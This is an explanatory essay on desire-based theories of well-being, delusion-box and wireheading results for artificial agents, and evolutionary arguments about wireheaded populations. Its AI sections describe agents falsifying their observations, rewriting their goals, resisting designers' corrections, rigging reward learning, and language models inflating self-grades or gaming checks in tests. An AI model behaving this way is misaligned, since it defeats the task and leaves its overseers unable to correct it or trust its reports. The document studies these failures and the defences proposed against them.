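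A subtler proposal, actualism, judges every possible outcome by the desires a person actually has. If Kate takes the pill, she actually wants the tree to be red, so the paint benefits her. But actualism would use those same desires to judge the outcome in which someone painted the tree without giving her the pill, and would find it just as good for her. The pill itself adds nothing. Unfortunately, this means that the paint would have benefited a Kate who had never thought about the tree. The philosopher Eden Lin points out that actualism can even imply that someone would have been well off in a world that frustrated every desire they had there. And whoever is holding the pill still knows that Kate will receive a benefit if he gives it to her and won't if he doesn't.

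A third option is to count only present desires. Heathwood notes that Sidgwick described a theory of this kind, on which your future good is what you would want now if you foresaw all the consequences of your options and imagined them fully. It implies that Faith would be better off as an astronaut, because that is what she wants before taking any pill. But it also implies that a young man who wouldn't care about his old age even after thinking it through would get no benefit from saving for it. The bookseller's order would not benefit the woman until the hypnotist had finished. And if what is best for you is whatever you now most want, you didn't sacrifice your interests when you diverted the trolley onto yourself.

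Counting idealised desires, the ones people would have after careful, informed reflection, doesn't solve the problem either. If we idealise only the woman's present self, we are again counting only present desires. If we also idealise her future selves, the desire for the book counts again, because she could learn every relevant fact about *The Song of Roland* and still want it.

More recently, *Well-being and the problem of unstable desires* proposes giving unstable desires less weight instead of excluding them. It argues that how much a person benefits from satisfying a desire should depend on the desire's average strength and on how long the person has it. This would reduce the value of satisfying a craving that lasts only a few minutes each morning. But it would also give a manipulator a reason to make desires permanent. If Kate kept wanting the tree to be red for the next forty years,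 her desire could carry as much weight as a lifelong ambition.

### Making benefit depend on the chooser

Dietz's most promising formulation makes well-being relative to whoever is making a choice. From that person's point of view, satisfying a desire counts as a benefit only if the desire would exist whatever they chose. While the hypnotist is deciding whether to give the woman a desire for *The Song of Roland*, he can't count satisfying it as a benefit to her. The bookseller can, because she will have the desire whatever he does. After the hypnosis, the hypnotist can too, so he has a reason to buy her the book.

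This gets the right answer at each decision, but only by giving up the idea that there is a single fact about how well someone's life is going. While a man is deciding whether to give Kate the pill, her score from his point of view is +2 either way. For a neighbour who can't influence him, it is +2 without the pill and +3 with it, so the neighbour should think that the pill benefits her. By the next day, the man can agree. If Kate has no say, she should hope that he gives her the pill, while he should see no benefit to her in giving it. The reactive view was supposed to respect Kate's own perspective, but in this version the man's judgement of her good conflicts with hers.

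### What Kate has reason to do

Dorsey avoids the problem by applying the reactive idea to reasons instead of well-being. He accepts that a new satisfied desire can make you better off. But under the rule he applied to Faith's pill, your reasons come from what you want independently of the act you are considering.

Heathwood first took Dorsey to be counting only the desires people have when they act, but Dorsey also counts past and future desires, so his rule has to exclude desires that depend on the act. Without this exclusion, Faith's reasons would depend on which option she chose. If she took the pill, she would have had most reason to take it, because she would then want to be a pilot for the rest of her life. If she became an astronaut instead, she would have had no reason to take it.

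Dorsey's rule handles the hypnotised reader well. If we extend it to reasons for helping others, the hypnotist has no reason to create the desire, but once he has created it, he has a reason to supply the book. It is strange for the woman's well-being to depend on who is asking, but not for the hypnotist's reasons to change with his options.

The difficulty is that self-interest can now recommend the option that leaves you worse off. Dorsey imagines an athlete who can pursue his Olympic ambitions with mixed success or take a pill that makes him want only to be competent at shuffleboard. Dorsey grants that the athlete would have greater well-being with the pill, but thinks taking it would be a terrible tragedy. Dietz replies that anyone who finds this tragic surely thinks the pill would make the athlete *worse* off. The example therefore gives us a reason to doubt that the pill would increase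 his well-being, but no reason to think that prudence should ignore well-being.

*Normativity, prudence and welfare* (2024) offers Dorsey limited support. It argues that claims about prudence bear directly on what to do, whereas claims about welfare don't, so someone who thinks nobody has reason to do anything can still coherently say who is well off. If so, welfare and prudence are separate concepts. But separate concepts can still always favour the same option, and Dorsey needs cases in which welfare and prudence favour different ones.

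Dorsey's rule also seems too strict about ordinary changes of taste. Yu describes someone who has never tried Burmese food and would rather have Japanese, but who would want Burmese food far more if she tried it. Surely she has some reason to try it. Dorsey could answer that she already wants to eat well, so the reason doesn't depend on a new desire. But that answer doesn't work for Steven, whose depression leaves him with no wish to live in a climate he will like.

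Dorsey's rule sometimes excludes every preference that might guide a choice. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers a person who would prefer to be single if they married and to be married if they stayed single. Each preference depends on the choice, so the rule ignores both. Bykvist argues that a life should be judged by how you feel about it while leading it. The person could then compare how they would feel about marriage if married with how they would feel about single life if single. By this standard, Kate's feelings about the tree count when we assess her life with the pill. If the tree makes her gladder to be living that life, the pill has something in its favour.

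Dietz concludes that people may have to accept the proactive view of well-being and find other reasons against changing desires. The athlete has a reason to be true to himself, and other people have a reason to respect his autonomy. But these reasons compete with reasons to make him better off. Dietz thinks we would have to concede that creating a new desire is the right thing to do if the gain is large enough, or if the desire doesn't interfere with existing ones.

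### Giving existing preferences priority

Barry's comparison with population ethics suggests one more approach. Many people think it is wrong to create a person who will be miserable, but that there is no duty to create one who will be happy. Preference-affecting views treat desires similarly, giving priority to those a person already has. On the version that suited Steven's case, a new frustrated desire counts against a change, but a new satisfied one doesn't count in its favour. In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, Michael St. Jules lets Arneson's existing attitudes decide whether the pill would be better for him. He expects most utilitarians to disagree and say that, side effects aside, we should in principle force Arneson to take the pill even if he prefers not to.

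On this version, Kate's existing desires give her +2. The pill lowers her score to +1 if the tree is green and leaves it at +2 if the tree is red. Painting the tree red therefore helps her once she wants it red, but taking the pill and then painting the tree leaves her no better off than doing neither. Unlike antifrustrationism, this view allows a life to be better than no life at all.

It is hard to decide which desires a person "already has". If we count from birth, nearly all of Kate's adult desires are new, and the view becomes almost indistinguishable from antifrustrationism. If we count from each decision, then by tomorrow her wish about the tree will be an existing desire and her score will be +3. We would then have to look back on the pill as a benefit, which is the same problem Dietz found with making well-being relative to the chooser. This matters less if we only need a rule for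 making decisions, because such a rule never gives anyone a reason to hand out the pill. But the rule doesn't settle whether Kate is better off for having taken it.

The view so far is neutral about the pill, so it gives the man no reason to withhold it if he would gain even slightly from giving it to Kate. A hidden desire like those Yu attributes to Faith would protect her better. Most people don't want others to alter their desires without asking, and if Kate feels this way, the pill frustrates a desire she already has. Even the simple balance then counts against the pill. Without it, she has seven satisfied desires and four frustrated ones, for a score of +3. With it, she has seven satisfied and five frustrated, for +2. To make up the difference, the pill would have to make her want a red tree twice as strongly as she wants people to leave her desires alone.

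## The delusion box: artificial agents that can falsify their own observations

A delusion box is an imaginary device that rewrites what an artificial agent observes, using a program that the agent supplies. Ring and Orseau used it in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) to ask which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. The choice resembles the one in Nozick's experience machine thought experiment, but an artificial agent's choice follows from its utility function, so we can calculate it instead of surveying people.

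### Four agents and a box

At each step the agent outputs an action and a program for the box. The world responds to the action with an observation, which the program turns into what the agent sees. The first program leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it at any step.

Ring and Orseau modelled their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run it, but it suggests what an agent with unlimited intelligence would do. The four agents differ mainly in their utility functions.

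The reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1, which arrives as part of its observations. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Suppose it expects an average reward of 0.5 if it leaves a working box alone. On Ring and Orseau's argument, it will use the box by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. (The general threshold is 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box.)

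The goal-seeking agent scores a point when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the point loses half its value with each step the agent takes. If the agent could use the box to fake success in three observations but would need ten steps to reach the goal, it would score 1/8 of a point with the box and 1/1,024 by doing the real work. The agent will then use the box even if it thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the box exists.

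The prediction-seeking agent scores by correctly predicting what it will see next. The real world is complicated and hard to predict, so the agent programs the box to show something monotonous.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to avoid using the box. Its score depends on ruling out hypotheses about the world, and a display it programmed itself gives it no new information about what is outside the box.

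Ring and Orseau compare the first three agents to drug users. The reinforcement-learning agent can forge its reward and still see everything else, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, which blinds them. In a second version of the model, the world can also alter the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best strategy for a reinforcement-learning agent is then the same as for an agent whose only goal is survival. The box guarantees a perfect reward, so the only remaining danger is that something will change the agent so that it stops using the box. Such an agent would have a reason to guard itself rather than sit passively like an addict in a science-fiction story.

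Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. This solves the problem but gives up most of what people would want an AI to do. Marta, for example, wants her brother to recover, but a knowledge-seeking doctor might find his illness more informative than his recovery.

### Scoring the world instead of the readings

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, looked for a remedy that would work with ordinary goals. He used his own dogs as an example. He cared whether they were happy, and he believed they were resting in the kitchen although he could neither see nor hear them. He was judging their happiness from a model of the world that he had built from past observations. Watching a film on television would change what he saw without changing what he believed about the dogs.

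He proposed that an agent should calculate utility in two steps. The agent first uses its history of actions and observations to learn a model of the world. It then scores the state of the world according to that model, averaging over the possible states, weighted by probability, if it is unsure. Its past actions matter because they include its instructions to the box, so an agent that remembers telling the box to display good news won't treat the display as evidence.

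Suppose an agent can either make 3 paperclips or use a box that sets its paperclip display to 10 without making any. If the agent's utility is the number on the display, making paperclips scores 3 and using the box scores 10, so it uses the box. If its utility is the number of paperclips in its model of the world, making paperclips still scores 3 but using the box scores 0. The second agent predicts that the display would show 10, but this gives it no reason to use the box.

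Whether the second agent avoids the box depends on the accuracy of its model. If it gave a probability of 0.4 to the theory that the box really makes the paperclips it shows, the box would be worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the agent would choose it. It would then be mistaken about what the box does, whereas the first agent uses the box knowing exactly what it does. In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that his agents need an accurate model, but thinks an inaccurate one would cause much simpler disasters first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

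Hibbard also gives an agent a positive reason to avoid the box, which is its need for accurate information about the world. In one example, the agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts a true-or-false variable. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. An agent that watches it can be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875 points per step. An agent that replaces its observations loses track of the variable and averages 0.5. But in a completely predictable world, an agent with a perfect model would no longer need to observe anything, so it would lose this reason to avoid the box.

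The proposal is also difficult to put into practice, because designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They have to describe what they care about and hope that the description matches something in the model. Hibbard's example is a function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent must work out which parts of its model represent John Smith and his health. Hibbard thinks designers could manage this for agents that act in the physical world, though he offers two small examples rather than a general proof.

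*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to any continuous utility function, so the agent no longer has to maximise an external reward signal. But this doesn't itself prevent self-delusion, since a designer could still choose a function that scores the agent's observations.

### Rewriting the goal

An agent that gains nothing by falsifying its observations might still gain by changing its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that submits its moves as text. A bug in the interface lets the program submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that scores every situation as perfect. Whether it does so depends on which of three ways it uses to evaluate the future.

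A *hedonistic* agent scores each future situation with whatever utility function it will have by then. It sends the command, because afterwards it will give every situation a perfect score. A *realistic* agent scores the future with its present utility function and foresees how the change will affect its behaviour. It doesn't send the command, because it would then be content with any position and lose at chess. An *ignorant* agent also uses its present utility function, but assumes that its behaviour will stay the same whatever it does to itself. It is therefore indifferent to the command and may send it by accident.

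The example of the paperclip agent helps show how this choice relates to the box. Suppose the agent's third option is to adopt a goal that gives every outcome a score of 10. After adopting it, the agent would stop making paperclips, and the display would show 0.

| What the agent scores | Which goal it uses | Honest work | Delusion box | Rewriting the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The display | Current | 3 | 10 | 0 |
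| The paperclips | Current | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The display | Future | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| The paperclips | Future | 3 | 0 | 10 |

Only the agent in the second row does its intended task. The agent in the first row refuses to rewrite its goal but uses the delusion box, while the agent in the fourth row rewrites its goal but doesn't use the box. A designer must therefore address the two problems separately. Everitt and colleagues use the word "wireheading" only for tampering with evidence or reward, and treat changes of goal as a different failure.

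Their main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by that function in every situation the agent reaches. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. The theorem assumes that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about the world depend directly on its modifications to itself, and that the agent knows what each modification would do. The agent must also be perfectly rational. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the result fails for agents whose rationality is limited.

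The hedonistic agent would accept Forrester's surgery, which makes people want whatever happens, and the realistic agent would refuse it. This difference doesn't settle what Nadia should do. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function, which they assume captures what the designers want, and they admit that this makes the good performance of realistic agents nearly tautological. Designers have a reason to prefer the original goal because they chose it for a purpose. But nobody designed Nadia, and the theorem gives no reason to think that her old desires should take priority over her new ones.

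Keeping a goal is also a problem if the goal is wrong. A realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function. If its designers meant the function to change as it learned more about what they wanted, the agent has a reason to stop itself from learning. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a small example in which an agent of this type gathers rocks and avoids the user, because the user might change its reward function.

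### A theorem and a counterexample

Hibbard's examples suggest that a utility function defined over the world is enough to prevent self-delusion. Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a version of this claim in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* and found an exception to it. They divide the state of the world into the delusion, which is whatever the agent's sensors do to the incoming signal, and the inner state, which is everything else.

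Everitt and Hutter's theorem of "no direct wireheading" assumes that the inner state and the delusion together describe the state completely, and that the utility function depends only on the inner state. The agent calculates an action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each inner state by the probability that the action leads to it, and adding up the results. The delusion doesn't appear in this sum, so the agent gains nothing from it. Everitt and Hutter compare the result to Nozick's experience machine, which an agent that maximises reward would enter but one that maximises the utility of the world's state would not.

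An agent that gains nothing by deluding itself may still have no reason to avoid it. If the paperclip agent could make its 3 paperclips and also set the display to 10, it would score 3 whether or not it changed the display, so under the theorem it would be indifferent. Hibbard's point about needing information would give the agent a reason to keep the display accurate, but only if it had further decisions to make.

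The counterexample works because sensors are part of the world. A utility function that scores each state by the agent's sensor signal in that state is a function of the state of the world, as Hibbard recommended. But it gives the highest score to any state in which the sensor is stuck at its maximum, so the agent will jam the sensor if it can. Similarly, the number on a display is a fact about the world, just like the number of paperclips in a box. An agent that cares about the number on the display could have a flawless model of the world and still use the delusion box.

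This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the function depends on the delusion and so breaks the second assumption. But it shows that designers have to keep the sensors out of what the function scores. That could be hard if the agent's model is a neural network and nobody can tell which parts represent the sensors. Everitt and Hutter also prove an approximate version. If the delusion can change a state's utility by at most some small amount, the agent can gain at most that amount by deluding itself. A paperclip agent that valued an impressive display as much as half a paperclip would still choose to make paperclips, for a utility of 3 rather than 0.5.

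### Learning a goal and steering the evidence

These results assume that the designers can write down a utility function. Nobody knows how to do this for a goal like making people happy, so many researchers would rather have the agent learn its goal from evidence, such as rewards, instructions or people's behaviour. The agent may then be able to influence what it learns.

Suppose an agent can make either 3 paperclips or 10 staples, and thinks it equally likely that people want one or the other. Each item is worth 1 if people want it and nothing if they don't. The agent could ask people which they want and then make it, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5. Or it could forge a message that says "staples", believe it, and make 10 staples. If the agent scores the result by what it will believe after reading the forgery, this plan scores 10.

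The forged message contains no information about what people want. Under the agent's present beliefs, the plan to make staples regardless is worth only 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is less than honest learning. So the plan looks good only because the agent scores it with beliefs that the plan produces. A hedonistic agent makes the same error when it scores plans by its future goals.

Everitt and Hutter study this problem in what they call value reinforcement learning, in which an agent treats reward as evidence about the true utility function. They show that without further restrictions, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser would. In their example, a chess program assigns a two-thirds probability to the theory that people want it to win and one-third to the theory that they want it to lose. It can reach a neutral position, worth 0 on either theory, or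 lose, which is worth −1 on the first theory and +1 on the second. The program loses on purpose and tampers with its sensor so that it reports a reward of 1. Since a reward of 1 for losing fits only the second theory, the program becomes certain that people want it to lose and values its loss at +1.

Their solution restricts the agent's actions by comparing two sets of beliefs. One set is about which readings the agent will receive, and the other is about which utility function is true. The second set implies how likely each reading would be if the signal were accurate. The agent may take only those actions after which the two sets give the same probability to every reading. If the paperclip agent plans to forge the message, it expects to read "staples" with certainty, but its beliefs about the utility function give that message a probability of one half, so the constraint rules out the forgery.

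No permitted action can therefore change, on average, what the agent believes about its goal. Asking people might raise the probability of staples from 0.5 to 1 or lower it to 0, but the average is still 0.5. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking the fridge for milk. Seeing milk there should convince you that you have some, but deciding to look should not. A self-deluding agent decides to look and holds a picture of milk in front of its eyes.

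Once the agent no longer gains from steering, it scores outcomes by its current beliefs about the goal. The chess program now values losing at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter's proof assumes that the two sets of beliefs agree whenever the sensors are working properly, and that at least one action satisfies the constraint. It also assumes that sensors work properly unless the agent deliberately interferes with them, because the constraint doesn't catch every fault. If the agent expects a reward of 0 under both sets of beliefs, for instance, a sensor stuck at 0 will go undetected. The utility functions the agent considers must not reward delusion, or the earlier counterexample applies again. The proof covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, so longer sequences remain an open problem.

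The first assumption is the hardest for designers to meet. Everitt and Hutter suggest finding a few states in which the sensors are known to be accurate and using them to work out the agent's prior beliefs about the goal. In a toy simulation with 20 states and ten possible utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. The reward-maximising agent always went to a state with a falsified reward, while the constrained agent worked out the right prior and took only actions that satisfied the constraint. It's unclear how well this would work when the list of possible goals is much longer, or when the true goal isn't on it.

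An agent can also steer what it learns without falsifying its observations. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Becoming a banker scores 10 if that is the child's goal, while becoming a doctor scores 1 if that is the goal. A child who wants the highest score will therefore ask the mother. Both parents would answer sincerely, but the child determines its own goal by deciding which parent to ask.

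Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which goal it learns. In their example, a child learns which career to pursue by asking a parent. If the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whatever the career, it still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 points instead of 1. In a simulation, both parents would have said "doctor", so the agent asked neither. It stayed undecided between banker and doctor and went straight for the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9. Judged by the goal its parents would have given it, it scored −0.1.

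They also show that it isn't enough for the average to stay the same. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the agent can switch its goal to making its own side lose. The chance that it will want white to win is one half either way, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A safer process, which they call uninfluenceable, makes the goal depend only on facts about the world that the agent can't affect.

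One way to achieve this is to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent. If you tell an agent to pursue the goal that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. If you tell it to pursue the goal that someone *would have* written had you never switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. But the designers must define precisely what counts as writing a goal, and the agent must be able to work out what would have happened. The designers also have to settle a great deal in advance because, according to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who wants to be able to correct mistakes later may therefore have to accept some risk that the agent will influence the corrections.

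### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In one condition, an outside check determined the reward. In a second, the model also graded its own answer, but the outside check still determined the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward, so the model controlled its own reward.

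On summaries, Llama's reward in the third condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With outside grading, its accuracy was about 0.20. The gap between self-grade and accuracy reached about 0.92 for summaries when the grade controlled the reward, compared with 0.55 when it didn't. For film reviews, the gap was about 0.20 when the grade controlled the reward and close to zero or negative when it didn't. Mistral still got about 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

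The useful comparison is between the second and third conditions, because the models graded themselves in both. On summaries they were overconfident even with nothing to gain, and control over the reward made this considerably worse. The outside check probably exaggerates the overconfidence, since it measured how closely a summary's wording matched a reference, and a good summary can use different words. The rise in grades is also unsurprising, since training in the third condition rewarded only high grades. The experiment shows that small models learn to exploit such a set-up within 500 rounds of training, but it doesn't show that a model would seek out control over its reward.

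Newer models also game their grading. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in tests by the security startup Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1 per cent, while several other models cheated at least 10 per cent of the time. In most cheating of this kind, the model passes a check without doing the task but does not alter its own observations.

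A game called Tomato Watering comes closer to the delusion box, because it has a square that makes every tomato look watered. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found that GPT-5-mini earned 13.26 points on the visible score and 3.41 on a hidden score that measured the intended task. They had not told the model what the task was, so confusion may explain some of the gap. But when they trained smaller models on other games from the same collection, rewarding the visible score tended to widen the gap.

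### A faithful agent with the wrong goal

Everitt and colleagues remark that protection against self-modification is little consolation if the original utility function is bad. The same is true of protection against the delusion box. These theorems guarantee only that an agent will be free of wireheading relative to its own utility function. An agent with an accurate model, a stable goal and no wish to falsify its evidence could still devote itself to making paperclips that nobody wants.

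An agent whose goal was to maximise Marta's score on the simple count would also keep its sensors accurate and refuse to alter its own goal, but it might still alter her desires instead of curing her brother.

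## Natural selection: whether wireheaded creatures would be outcompeted

If an AI made people content with whatever happened, they might stop bothering to have children, and the descendants of people who had refused the change would eventually replace them. One commenter in the 2010 LessWrong thread gave this answer to the sceptic who held that every way of satisfying us is wireheading. The argument seems to distinguish changing the world from changing ourselves without relying on anyone's values.

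### Twenty-three generations

Suppose that 99 per cent of a population are wireheads. Wireheads leave 0.9 offspring each on average, everyone else leaves 1.1, and children become wireheads only if their parents were. Wireheads outnumber everyone else 99 to 1 at first, and that ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, each generation. The two groups are therefore equal in size after about 23 generations (ln 99 / ln 1.22).

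| Generation | Wireheads | Others | Wireheads' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990,000 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 10 | 345,000 | 26,000 | 93% |
| 23 | 88,000 | 90,000 | 49% |
| 46 | 7,800 | 802,000 | 1% |

Even a small minority can take over if its advantage lasts. But at 25 years per generation, it takes nearly six centuries to become half the population, which by then has fallen to less than a fifth of its original size.

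The assumption that children live as their parents did is doubtful, because wireheading itself isn't inherited. Suppose one in five of the non-wireheads' children takes up wireheading in each generation. The non-wireheads then multiply by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 per generation, less than the wireheads' 0.9. They never catch up, and both groups dwindle. Selection would then have to act on traits that people do inherit, such as how strongly wireheading tempts them.

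The sceptic replied that an AI could secure our survival as well as our contentment. If machines raised the wireheads' children, so that wireheads also left 1.1 offspring each, the ratio would stay at 99 to 1. If they left 1.09, the two groups would be equal in number after about 500 generations. If the AI arranged for them to leave 1.2, they would displace everyone else.

Natural selection acts against the contentment, false beliefs or altered desires of wireheaded creatures only to the extent that these leave them with fewer offspring. The evolutionary reply shows that wireheads would probably not last if nobody looked after them, but the sceptic had in mind wireheads looked after by a very capable AI.

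### What parents want

Selection has also had a long time to shape our existing motives. If it favoured people who care about the world itself over people who care only about their own feelings, that would count against the claim that we only ever want to feel satisfied. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argue that it probably did. They concentrate on parents because caring for one's own children spreads one's genes, so their argument doesn't depend on whether self-sacrifice can evolve.

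A mother who wants her sick son to recover may want this for its own sake, which would make her a psychological altruist. Or she may be a hedonist, who ultimately wants only pleasure and freedom from pain, and helps her son to relieve her own distress at his illness. She may also have both motives. Sober and Wilson see no reason to think that altruism would have been less likely than hedonism to arise in our ancestors, or would have used more energy, but they think it would have been more reliable at getting parents to help their children.

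Sober and Wilson argue in *Unto Others* that natural selection would favour parents who care about their children for the children's own sake over parents who help them only for the sake of their own pleasure or relief from pain. Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, finds four arguments for this in their book and rejects all of them. Two of the arguments concern parents who help only because believing that a child is in trouble causes them pain. The belief will sometimes fail to cause pain, and the feelings involved also have to be strong enough to outweigh rival pleasures such as chocolate ice cream. Stich answers that fear works in the same way. In principle, people could have had a basic desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger. Instead they feel fear, and they fear a tiger on the path much more than stubbing a toe as they run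 away. If selection could produce fear of the right strength, it could presumably do the same for parents' feelings about their children. Altruists need some fine-tuning too, because other desires might outweigh their concern for their children.

Sober and Wilson also argue that two motives are more reliable than one. If each would get a parent to help 90 per cent of the time, and they fail independently, at least one will work 99 per cent of the time. But backup systems have drawbacks, and organisms often evolve without them. Stich points out, for example, that people have only one heart and one liver.

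He takes the remaining argument more seriously. A hedonist parent helps because she believes that helping will make her feel better, and experience could undermine that belief. If Marta's mother sat up with her son night after night and felt no better, she might conclude that looking after him wasn't worth the trouble. An altruist's desire doesn't depend on that belief, so this kind of disappointment couldn't remove it.

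Stich answers that some of the mind's belief-like states barely respond to evidence. People can have mistaken theories about the grammar of their own language and still speak it correctly, because the rules they use don't change to fit the theories. Some psychologists think that young children have innate assumptions about physical objects, which still affect how people perform in experiments after they have learned physics that contradicts those assumptions. If a parent's assumption that helping will make her feel better is equally resistant to evidence, a hedonist will be just as dependable as an altruist. Stich concludes only that the evolutionary argument doesn't settle whether parents are hedonists.

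In *Psychological hedonism, evolutionary biology, and the experience machine*, Lemos (2004) also finds the argument too weak in its current form. He thinks Nozick's experience machine is better evidence against psychological hedonism, and defends the thought experiment against objections from Sober and Wilson and from Silverstein. Stich goes further in a later paper, arguing that even if some or all human groups are psychologically altruistic, there may be no purely evolutionary explanation for it.

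These parents behave alike only as long as helping is the main way to stop feeling bad. Suppose Marta's mother could take a drug that removed her distress. Stich describes two kinds of hedonist, and they would respond differently. The first feels bad now and assumes that helping will end it. The drug would also end it, with less effort, so she has no reason to prefer ringing the hospital. The second assumes that she will feel bad later unless she helps. If she holds that assumption firmly enough, she will still expect to suffer even if she takes the drug, and so she will help. An altruist would help in any case. Our ancestors had few such drugs, so selection had little opportunity to favour one of these parents over another, but which of them we resemble matters more as the drugs improve.

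### Why people invented contraception

Human motives in general are only loosely connected to reproduction. People who wanted as many descendants as possible would be eager to donate sperm or eggs, but hardly anyone is. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky offers an explanation in his essay *Thou Art Godshatter*. Until the twentieth century nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness, which is roughly how many copies of an individual's genes exist in later generations, including copies that relatives pass on. An animal can't work out that eating sugary food in autumn will give it the fat to survive winter and mate in spring, but it will eat the food anyway if it likes the taste. Selection therefore favoured brains that found things such as food, sex, status and allies rewarding, because those things had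 usually led to offspring. When our ancestors later became able to plan ahead, they planned how to get the same rewards, and their descendants invented chocolate for its taste and condoms to have sex without conceiving.

As Armstrong argued, an act is wireheading only relative to somebody's goal. Tomasik (2014) reports a friend's suggestion that society as a whole is drifting toward wireheading through junk food, films, video games and sex with birth control, and he agrees that many human values now resemble wireheading in his friend's sense. But a couple who want sex and don't want a baby get what they want by using a condom. Reproduction was not their goal. It was not natural selection's goal either, because natural selection is a process in which some genes become more common, and it has no goals.

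Tomasik is more interested in why evolved creatures don't fake their rewards more often. Simple animals don't know how. They may stumble on a drug, but if the drug is common enough for long enough, selection will favour animals that don't find it very rewarding. Boredom also helps prevent the problem, because an animal that never tired of one source of pleasure might keep at it until it died of thirst.

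More sophisticated animals get some of their rewards from beliefs, such as the relief of believing they are safe from a predator. In principle they could get this relief just by changing the belief, but people can't believe things at will. Someone running from a lion can't decide to believe she is relaxing on a beach. People can change their beliefs indirectly, for instance by turning to their favourite news source to debunk something troubling they have read.

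Some people know how to deceive themselves and choose not to. Tomasik explains this with a simplified utility function, in which a parent's utility is her own happiness plus half the happiness of each of her children. Suppose a parent and her two children each have a happiness of 6. The parent's utility is 6 + 3 + 3 = 12. If she enters Nozick's machine alone, her own happiness rises to 10 but that of each neglected child falls to 1, so her utility is 10 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 11 and she should stay out. She makes this calculation with the values and beliefs she has before entering, like the realistic agents that refuse to rewrite their own goals.

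Caring about other people's *happiness* gives her a reason not to abandon them, but no reason to keep all three of them out of the machine. If they enter together, her utility is 10 + 5 + 5 = 20, and Nozick allowed other people to plug in too. She also needs to care about something besides anyone's feelings to have a reason for all of them to stay out. Tomasik says many people do, since they want to create real art and discover real knowledge. Most of the people Cosker-Rowland surveyed chose a real life over an equally happy one in the machine.

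Tomasik calls his argument speculative. He has heard of AI programs that wireheaded themselves, and he allows that wireheading may be more common than his reasoning suggests. His explanation concerns temptations that creatures can recognise or have met before, so it gives little reason to expect them to resist a new one that works differently.

### Competition against everything enjoyable

The evolutionary reply is reassuring only if we would welcome the creatures that win the competition. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two futures in which we would not.

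In one future, people have become uploads, minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. Some find it cheaper to hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally their decision-making. Those who prefer to do these things for themselves gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. The resulting society might be richer and more intricate than ours but contain nobody who is conscious. In the other future, the workers are still conscious, but the most competitive way to live is to do endless dull work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of economic output. Humour, love, games and music have disappeared because they take time away from work.

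We already do many things that look useless, and selection hasn't removed them. One explanation is that they are signals that are hard to fake. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to carry it, and a good joke may show something similar about the person who tells it. Play might survive in Bostrom's futures for the same reason, but he doubts that we can rely on this. Many such displays help animals to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need. Uploads might also hire auditors to inspect each other's minds instead of relying on displays. And some displays, such as gang violence, aren't worth preserving.

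Bostrom calls beings that keep their consciousness and their pastimes *eudaemonic*. They could lose the competition without dying out, if they kept their numbers but controlled a shrinking share of the world's resources. He would still count that as a disaster because of everything those resources could have supported. He also rejects the idea that the winners would deserve to win. A plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call that a good outcome.

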